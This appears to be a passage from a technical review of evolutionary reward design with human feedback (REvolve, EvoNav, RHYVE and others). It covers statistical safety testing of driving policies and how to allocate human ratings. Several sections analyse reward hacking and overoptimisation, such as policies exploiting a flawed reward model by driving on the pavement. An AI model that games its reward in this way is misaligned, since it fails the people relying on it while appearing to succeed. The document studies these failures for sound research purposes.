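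More training makes a hackable reward program riskier, because overoptimisation can set in late. A program that produces a good driver after 500,000 steps could produce a bad one after five million. Skalse and colleagues recommend learning a policy in a safe, controlled setting and validating it before use. For REvolve, this means people should judge the driving again after each retraining.

Reward models, which RLHF fits to people's choices, can also make a disastrous mistake even when their average error is low. Suppose ordinary driving earns 0.8 points per step and driving on the pavement should lose 10, but the model gives pavement driving 1 point and gets everything else right. If pavement driving makes up one step in 10,000 of the data, the model's average error is only 0.0011 points. A policy trained on this model would still earn the most reward by driving on the pavement all the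 time.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this kind of failure to a shift in the data. The reward model learns from the starting policy's behaviour, but training moves the policy away from that behaviour. The paper proposes repeatedly refitting the reward model, with more weight on examples that resemble the current behaviour. This improved results on summarising text and training chatbots.

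REvolve has no reward model to refit, but checking a reward program against recorded driving would give the same false reassurance. The program could score every recording sensibly and still reward behaviour that no recording contains.

### REvolve's reward program in two new environments

Hazra and colleagues tested whether their best driving reward works outside the city where they evolved it. The first new environment had marked lanes, a completely different landscape and similar traffic. The second had more traffic, with several moving cars. They trained policies from scratch in each environment, using the rewards each method had already found.

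| Driver | New landscape: fitness | Steps out of 1,500 | Heavier traffic: fitness | Steps out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 1,000 |
| REvolve | 0.86 | 1,146 | 0.68 | 135 |
| EUREKA | 0.73 | 759 | 0.57 | 99 |
| Expert reward | 0.71 | 710 | 0.48 | 71 |

REvolve's reward beat the two alternatives in both places, which is good evidence that its advantage was not limited to the original city. But the fitness scores are very misleading in heavier traffic, because REvolve scored 91% as much as the human but lasted less than 14% as long.

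The fitness formula gives −1 for a collision, but if the final score is an average over the steps driven, a crash on step 135 lowers it by only about 0.01. Anyone who saw only the fitness column would think the car drives nearly as well as a person.

Hazra and colleagues trained new policies, so they tested the reward program and not the original driving policy. They don't report how well that original policy would drive in a new town without retraining, which is closer to what happens when a company sells a car.

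Hazra and colleagues suggest that the policy's vision network sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars. This is plausible, but the reward may also be part of the cause, since the winning program's limit on the total reward largely cancels its collision penalty. Giving the policy the exact positions of the other cars would help distinguish the two explanations. Hazra and colleagues propose more advanced vision models as a remedy, but a new vision model would also be a new learner, and the results of Booth and colleagues are a good reason to retest the reward program with it.

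Moving from a simulator to a real road adds another risk, even with a perfect reward. If the simulated tyres grip too well, a policy that corners fast could rank above a cautious one in the simulator but below it on a wet street.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. A finite list of policies guarantees that a useful safe substitute exists for a reward, but not for a world model. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a milder version of the problem can't occur.

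Hazra and colleagues call real-world use a key open question. They cite a later study as a sign that transfer to the real world can work. In that study, Ma and colleagues applied EUREKA to a balancing task on a physical four-legged robot.

### What reading the code can reveal

Hazra and colleagues argue that reward programs suit safety-critical uses such as driving better than RLHF's reward models do, because people can read the programs. Reading a program can reveal some faults, such as a missing term for progress, or a term with the wrong sign that rewards a robot hand for moving away from the object it should grasp.

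Other faults take some arithmetic to find. One parent program in the team's crossover illustration has a speed term based on the gap between the car's speed and 9.75 metres per second. The term caps the gap at 1 and gives more reward for a smaller gap. Every speed below 8.75 therefore gets the same reward, so a parked car scores as well on this term as one doing 8.7, and an agent that starts from rest gets no signal to speed up. A hurried reader would probably believe the comment beside the code, which describes the term as encouraging a speed of 9 to 10.5.

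Computers can do part of the checking. Wang and colleagues ran each program on dummy inputs and, if it crashed, asked the language model for a new version, up to three times. But an agent can still learn nothing from a program that runs without errors.

They also used an automatic warning for possible reward hacking, triggered when an agent's average reward exceeded 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%. Removing this warning raised success on their corridor task from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to rewrite working programs. With three runs per setting, part of that gain could be luck.

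The study by Booth and colleagues gives the best evidence on how far readability goes, since a reward made of four numbers is about as readable as a reward can be. One expert, whose agent was supposed to avoid hunger, submitted this one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The highest-scoring policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 points per step while staying hungry. Yet each number looks reasonable, because the best condition gets the most points and the worst gets the least.

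Of the 30 experts, 16 submitted rewards that encouraged the wrong behaviour in at least one layout of the grid. Among all 30, 83% judged how good each condition was on its own, and only about 30% mentioned how reward adds up over time. Reading a reward program term by term can lead to the same mistake, because the agent maximises the total reward.

A reader who avoids this mistake still knows only what the training encouraged. After training, the policy's neural network drives the car without the reward program, and nobody can read that network the way they can read 20 lines of Python. An RLHF policy is just as opaque, so REvolve's advantage in readability is limited to the reward.

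Readable code makes a faulty reward easier to repair. But the experiments by Hazra and colleagues measure how well the policies drive and don't test whether people who read the code can predict or prevent dangerous driving.

### What a clean test record can guarantee

Testing needs no theory about the reward or the search. Designers fix one policy, record it in new situations and count the failures. If the policy fails in a share p of all such clips, the chance of seeing n clean clips in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that n clean clips still allow at 95% confidence:

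| Clips without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0.99% |

A REvolve evaluator sees at most twenty clips in ten comparisons, and a car that fails in one clip out of eight on average could get through all twenty without failing. If 300 clips show no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

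A car that fails in 1% of 35-second clips fails about once an hour, because an hour contains about 100 such clips. Designers would need about 3,000 hours without a crash to show with the same confidence that a car crashes less than once in 1,000 hours. A simulator can run that many hours if a computer can recognise the failure.

Designers who measure a score instead of counting failures can use the Hoeffding bound, which works for any score with a known minimum and maximum. Booth and colleagues used it to compare rewards. With scores between 0 and 1, the average over 300 clips is within 0.08 of the true average with 95% confidence. With 20 clips, the margin is 0.30, which is wider than the gap between REvolve and the expert reward in either new environment.

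The clips have to be independent. Three hundred recordings of the same quiet street are worth far fewer than 300.

The test clips also have to be new, because using them to pick the winner spoils the result. Suppose all 112 policies from a REvolve run fail in 13.9% of clips. If each one drives 20 test clips, five or six will have no failures by luck and could look safe. Designers can choose the winner first and then test it on 300 new clips. If they want to test all 112 and keep the guarantee for whichever one they pick, each policy needs about 770 clips without a failure.

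The guarantee covers the policy, not its reward program. To make the same claim about the program, designers would have to treat each full training run as one trial. Even if 20 runs all produced good drivers, the true rate of bad ones could still be almost one in seven. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs, all good, or 15,000 GPU-hours at REvolve's rate for driving.

The limit on the failure rate holds only for the conditions tested. Policies trained on REvolve's best reward lasted an average of 1,146 steps in one new environment and 135 in the other, so a low failure rate in light traffic doesn't show that a car can handle heavy traffic.

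## How should a limited amount of human judgement be spent?

A team with a fixed number of human judgements can judge many candidates a few times each or fewer candidates more often. When training takes as much computation as it does in REvolve, it is better to train slightly fewer candidates and judge each one more often. The team can also save judgements by dropping clearly weak candidates early and automatically checking whatever can be measured. But no way of distributing judgements removes a bias that most evaluators share.

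### More candidates or more ratings each?

Suppose people give 160 ratings in total. True fitness varies between candidates with a standard deviation of 1, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. With n candidates, each one gets 160/n ratings, so its average rating has an error variance of 4n/160, or n/40. The selection formula used earlier then gives the winner's expected true fitness, where e(n) is the expected highest value of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

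```
expected true fitness of winner = e(n) / √(1 + n/40)
```

| Candidates | Ratings each | e(n) | Expected true fitness of winner | Training, at 50 GPU-hours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 1.42 | 1.30 | 400 GPU-hours |
| 16 | 10 | 1.77 | 1.49 | 800 GPU-hours |
| 32 | 5 | 2.07 | 1.54 | 1,600 GPU-hours |
| 80 | 2 | 2.43 | 1.40 | 4,000 GPU-hours |

Extra candidates help at first because the best of a larger group is better. Beyond about 30, each candidate gets too few ratings to identify the best one. Any number from 20 to 40 gives nearly the same result.

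The compute needed for training favours using fewer candidates. Each driving generation in REvolve takes about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Going from 16 candidates to 32 would double that and raise the winner's expected fitness by 0.05. Keeping 16 candidates and doubling the ratings would raise it from 1.49 to 1.61, and the 160 extra clips, at 35 seconds each, would take about an hour and a half to watch.

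The case for more ratings is even stronger when training and ratings are compared by price. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) put GPU time at about 50 cents an hour in *EvoNav*, a system for designing robot navigation rewards. At that rate, training one driving policy costs $25, which would buy about 130 ratings if viewers earn $20 an hour. For the price of 16 candidates with ten ratings each, a team could train 14 candidates and rate each one about 30 times, and the winner's expected fitness would be 1.60. A100s usually cost more than 50 cents an hour, which would favour ratings further.

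The best number of candidates also falls as the search goes on. If the standard deviation of true fitness drops to 0.5 because every policy now drives competently, it is best to divide 160 ratings among 12 to 14 candidates.

Training each program twice is less clearly worthwhile. Suppose 40% of the variance in true fitness comes from training luck, which children don't inherit. With 160 ratings, picking the best of 16 programs trained once gives an inheritable gain of 0.90, while picking the best of eight trained twice gives 0.85. Repeated training is better only when luck accounts for most of the variance, as it may have for the hopping robot in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

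All of these figures assume independent ratings, so each one needs a new clip.

### Put the comparisons where they change the decision

An even split wastes judgements on candidates that nobody will choose. Suppose people first rate each of the 16 candidates five times, which uses half of the 160 ratings. The team then keeps the best four and collects 20 more ratings for each. By a rough calculation, this raises the winner's expected fitness from 1.49 with an even split to about 1.6. An even split would need more than 250 ratings to do as well.

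The best way to allocate votes depends on the decision they inform. *Cost-Aware Optimal Pairwise Pure Exploration* (2025) points out that proving one option best requires only showing that it beats each of the others, which for 16 policies involves 15 of the 120 possible pairs. This suits the last generation, when the search only has to return a winner. In earlier generations, REvolve also has to decide which newcomers reach their island's average, so votes on policies close to that average matter most.

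Duelling-bandit methods choose the pairs automatically. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks from several options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the duelling version, the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) applies this to choosing between language models. The user sets an acceptable chance of error, and the algorithm is designed to meet it at the lowest average cost when some options cost more to sample than others. In a reward search, the cost could be the time a person spends watching, which is shorter for a car that crashes after five seconds.

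Closely related work by Karnin assumes that one option beats every other in a majority of votes. This assumption fails for the smooth, fast and cautious policies described earlier, which beat each other in a cycle. Near ties are a more common difficulty. If people prefer one policy 51% of the time, it takes about 10,000 votes for the lead to reach twice its standard error. A reward search therefore needs a cap on votes per pair. The cap does little harm, because two policies this closely matched are about equally good by the evaluators' standard.

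Re-rating the leaders corrects for the winner's curse. In the example with 16 candidates and ten ratings each, the winner's score exceeds its true fitness by 0.60 on average. If the team uses 120 ratings to choose a winner and saves 40 to re-rate it, the winner's expected fitness falls slightly, from 1.49 to 1.43. But the new ratings give an estimate of its fitness that selection hasn't inflated, with a standard error of 0.32. New evaluators should do the re-rating, since the original ones may have quirks that helped the winner.

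Hazra and colleagues used new evaluators only for the final ranking. Re-rating a few leading programs before they become parents would also make sense, because a rating mistake at that stage affects all of their children.

### Wait until the policies are good enough to compare

People can't learn much about two reward programs by watching two robots fall over. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, studied when comparisons between rewards become reliable. They used an automatic success score in place of human judges, and their procedure works as follows:

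1. Train a policy for a while, then save a checkpoint with the policy, the network that estimates future reward, and the state of the training algorithm.
2. Make a copy of the checkpoint for each reward, usually three.
3. Train each copy briefly on its own reward.
4. Score all the copies on the same task, and record the winner and its lead.
5. Repeat the comparison to see whether the same reward keeps winning.

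All rewards start from a shared checkpoint, so none benefits from a luckier start. In the main task, a simulated robot arm had to open a cabinet. The table shows how often repeated comparisons picked the same reward. Bold figures passed the reliability test, which required at least 75% agreement and a lead whose lower 95% confidence limit was above 0.01.

| Training before the copies | 50 further updates | 100 | 200 | 400 |
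|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | **100%** | **100%** |
| 1,500 | **75%** | **100%** | 50% | **100%** |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No comparison was reliable at the earliest checkpoint, and none passed the test at the last one either, so the pattern is less tidy than Wu and colleagues suggest. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward won every comparison with 100 further updates, and a different reward won every comparison with 400. A reward can therefore win consistently over a short period and still lose over a longer one.

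The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. They are all multiples of 25%, which suggests four repeats per setting. If three rewards were equally good, at least three of four repeats would agree about a third of the time by chance. Requiring a clear lead guards against some of this chance agreement.

Wu and colleagues then trained the arm on an easy, detailed reward before switching to one closer to the real task. Over eight runs, peak success averaged 0.389 with this schedule and 0.215 with the later reward throughout. The schedule did better in only five of the eight runs, and the difference in peaks was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). Success at the end of training was 0.163 with the schedule and 0.022 without it.

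Extra computation explains part of the gain in peak success. When the single-reward method got additional training equal to the computation used for the comparisons, its peak rose to 0.339, though its final success stayed at 0.019. Three selectors that kept changing the reward in response to recent scores did much worse, with peaks of 0.05 to 0.11, which suggests that reacting to every noisy score can be worse than making one early decision and keeping it.

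REvolve avoids the worst of this problem because people see only policies that have finished training. But a finished policy can still drive badly, especially in the first generation. If most cars crash, a computer can record which cars lasted longest, and people can save their votes for later generations, when the differences are harder to measure.

Evaluators could also judge policies trained from a shared checkpoint, which would take much less compute than training 16 policies from scratch. But a reward that improves a policy that can already drive may be useless for training one from scratch.

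### Screen candidates before anyone watches them

EvoNav searches for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowd, and it uses cheap tests before expensive ones. It works with eight programs at a time, in three stages:

- **Recorded runs.** For ten generations, each program scores ten recorded runs in each of 100 crowd scenes. EvoNav compares the program's ranking of the runs with a simple rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. This requires no training.
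- **Short training.** For 16 rounds, each program trains a small policy for 8,000 steps, and a language model edits the program in response to the results.
- **Full training.** For three rounds, each program trains a full policy for 10 million steps.

The 128 short training runs add up to about a million steps, a tenth of one full run. Zhao and colleagues put the total compute at 9.2 GPU-hours, compared with 36 for CARD, an earlier system that trains a full policy on every program that passes a filter.

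| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | 89.4% | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| EvoNav, recorded runs only | 90.1% | 7.6% | 2.6% |
| EvoNav, with short training | 92.9% | 5.9% | 1.4% |
| EvoNav, all three stages | 93.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement in success came before full training. The last stage mainly replaced collisions with timeouts, which is probably better in a crowd.

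The method depends on early rankings predicting later ones. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that scores have similar distributions at each stage, but this doesn't show that the same programs do well each time. The results of Wu and colleagues give reason to doubt the early rankings, because a policy trained for 8,000 steps may be too weak to show which reward is better.

EvoNav involves no human judges, and a language model produces the final ranking from the measured results. In a human-guided search, the low-compute stages could decide which programs get full training, so that people vote only on finished policies. This screening could discard a program even though people would have preferred its driving, so a lenient rule that removes only obvious failures would be safer.

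A recording of one good run can also serve as a test. *PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) ranks reward programs by two requirements: a program should reward an expert's run at least as highly as other recorded runs, within a small tolerance, and more highly than copies of the expert's run with random noise added. A program's score is the average of the rates at which it meets the two requirements. If it meets the first for 90 of 100 other runs and the second for all 50 noisy copies, it scores 0.95.

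This requires one demonstration and no training. For driving, a team could use the human driver it already recorded for comparison. But the test can reveal only faults that appear in the recordings. The five-line program that gives the maximum reward for circling a roundabout would pass unless one of the recorded cars circled.

Other automatic checks test the trained policy, and a team can treat them as hard constraints. For example, a driving policy might have to complete three simulated hours without a crash before anyone watches it. This would catch most policies that crash about once an hour. Even if the simulator runs no faster than real time, testing 16 policies adds 48 GPU-hours to the 800 for training.

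A hard constraint rejects any policy that fails it, however many votes the policy gets, so nobody has to decide how many votes should offset a crash. The constraint also directly reduces evaluators' shared tendency to overrate cars whose crashes they don't see.

Requiring candidates to show basic ability can harm a search in its early stages. In the first round of the jumping experiment by Yu and colleagues, the volunteer made a useful choice by picking a failed jump. A rule that every candidate must leave the ground would have removed that option.

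### Keep a small pool of proven programs

REvolve never removes a program from its database, so the number of old policies that might need new votes keeps growing. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the best five programs from the whole search. A new program that beats the worst of the five replaces it.

The language model writes 16 new programs per round in three roles. In one it proposes unusual designs, in another it makes cautious repairs to the current best program, and in the third it combines programs from the pool. It produces more unusual designs in early rounds and more repairs and combinations in later rounds.

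On a two-handed task with a pen, average success depended strongly on the size of the pool:

| Programs in the pool | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82% | 90% | 80% | 73% | 56% |

A pool of five was also best on the other three tasks in this test. Chang and colleagues argue that a smaller pool loses variety and a larger one breeds from too many weak programs.

A search with five rounds of 24 programs reached 95% on the pen task, and one with seven rounds of 16 reached 92%. The two searches trained similar numbers of programs (120 and 112), so splitting the budget into more rounds gave no clear advantage.

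All of these scores came from automatic measures. Human ratings are much noisier, and a policy that enters the pool by luck could stay there for several rounds. The small pool makes this easier to fix, because people only have to judge five policies again. But the best pool size might be larger with human ratings, since a pool of five is more likely to exclude a good program by mistake.

### Can a model do the judging?

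A learned surrogate evaluator is a model trained to predict people's judgements. A team could train one on REvolve's 1,400 comparisons and use it to judge new clips. REvolve was designed to avoid this kind of reward model, but here the model would only choose between finished policies. No policy would be trained on its scores, so the pressure to exploit its mistakes would be weaker than in RLHF. The surrogate would still learn the evaluators' shared biases along with their preferences.

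A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge rollouts without those votes. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025) uses one instead of people to judge rollouts and guide the rewriting of rewards. Its policies succeeded 93.73% of the time on average across four robot manipulation tasks, outperforming policies trained with expert-written rewards. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) combines the two approaches by training a reward function on a vision-language model's ratings.

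These results are useful for tasks where success is obvious, but they don't show that a model can judge whether a ride feels comfortable. *GoalLadder* (2025) also describes rewards learned from such models' comparisons of runs as substantially noisy, because the models make mistakes.

*PCGRLLM* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model's own scores direct a search. GPT-4o wrote rewards for agents that build small game levels to match a story, such as one in which the player must meet a bat before getting a key. To choose which reward to improve, the search used either a path-finding program that checked the levels or GPT-4o's own scores. The table shows level quality after a single attempt and after a search with feedback, for two ways of organising the search.

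| Source of the scores | Search method | Single attempt | With feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding check | Tree | 0.001 | 0.163 | +0.162 |
| Path-finding check | Graph | 0.053 | 0.142 | +0.090 |
| GPT-4o | Tree | 0.261 | 0.050 | −0.211 |
| GPT-4o | Graph | 0.125 | 0.069 | −0.056 |

Baek and colleagues conclude that inaccurate scores misdirected the search. That is plausible, but the starting points differ so much that part of the fall could be a return to normal after lucky first attempts. The path-finding check is still ahead on final scores alone, by 0.113 and 0.073. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well judge levels better.

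Suppose a biased machine judge has no random noise, but makes fixed errors that vary between candidates as much as true fitness does. Choosing the best of 16 candidates with this judge gives an expected true fitness of 1.25, the same as using four human ratings per candidate in the earlier example. Running the judge again doesn't help, because it repeats the same errors. If those errors are unrelated to the human raters' errors, combining the judge with ten human ratings per candidate raises the winner's expected fitness from 1.49 to 1.56.

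A whole driving search in REvolve needs at most about 31 hours of viewing, so replacing people completely would save little time. A model would be more useful for screening the hours of driving that people never see and flagging suspicious moments for them to judge. That could reduce the evaluators' shared bias by changing what they know.

People may do better to spend some of their voting time writing feedback instead. In a separate test, Baek and colleagues compared different kinds of automatically generated feedback. After six rounds, average scores were 0.427 with comments about the actual levels, 0.398 with general advice and 0.287 with no feedback. The gap between specific and general comments is small, but people who have already watched a clip can add a specific comment with little extra effort.

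### Use some judgement to preserve variety

People can also say which policies differ in ways that matter. Quality-diversity algorithms look for a range of good solutions instead of a single best one. A common version, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each. For a driving task, the search could use nine cells, one for each combination of three speed levels and three caution levels. A car that brakes early would then compete with other cautious cars, so a preference for confident-looking driving couldn't eliminate all of them.

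*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) asks people about behaviours to learn which differences should define the cells. Combined with MAP-Elites on standard test problems, it produced solutions that were more diverse by human standards than methods that learned the differences from data alone. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (2023) used a similar idea to substantially increase the variety of images generated from text. For driving, evaluators could watch three clips and say which two are most alike.

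*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model's feedback to search for varied opinion pieces and stories. The human raters did not know which method had produced each text, but they were the paper's authors and selected colleagues.

Preserving variety by dividing drivers into cells requires more human judgement. If REvolve divided its 200 comparisons evenly between nine cells, each cell would get about 22, and people would also have to judge which clips are alike. A few broad cells would therefore be more practical than a fine grid. REvolve's islands already preserve some variety without extra votes, although two islands can end up with similar drivers.

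### Effects on noise and bias

More ratings and better-chosen comparisons reduce random error, but reducing bias that raters share requires new information about the behaviour, such as the number of crashes. Few of these measures have been tested with people judging policies trained on generated reward programs.

| Measure | Random noise | Shared evaluator bias | Tested with people judging reward programs? |
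|---|---|---|---|
| More ratings per candidate | Reduces it | No effect | REvolve used one fixed number and didn't compare others |
| Dropping losers early, or a duelling bandit | Reduces it for the leaders | No effect | No |
| Re-rating by new evaluators | Removes selection luck from the winner's score | No effect | Only in REvolve's final ranking |
| Shared checkpoints and waiting for competence | Reduces training luck | No effect | No |
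| Staged screening | No direct effect | No direct effect | No |
| A small elite pool | No direct effect, but frees votes for re-rating | No effect | No |
| Hard constraints | No effect | Reduces it for measurable faults | Only a check that the code runs, in ICPL |
| Surrogate or machine judges | Can reduce it | Can copy it or add a different bias | No |
| Preserving variety | No effect | Limits the damage without removing the bias | REvolve's islands only, not learned measures of diversity |
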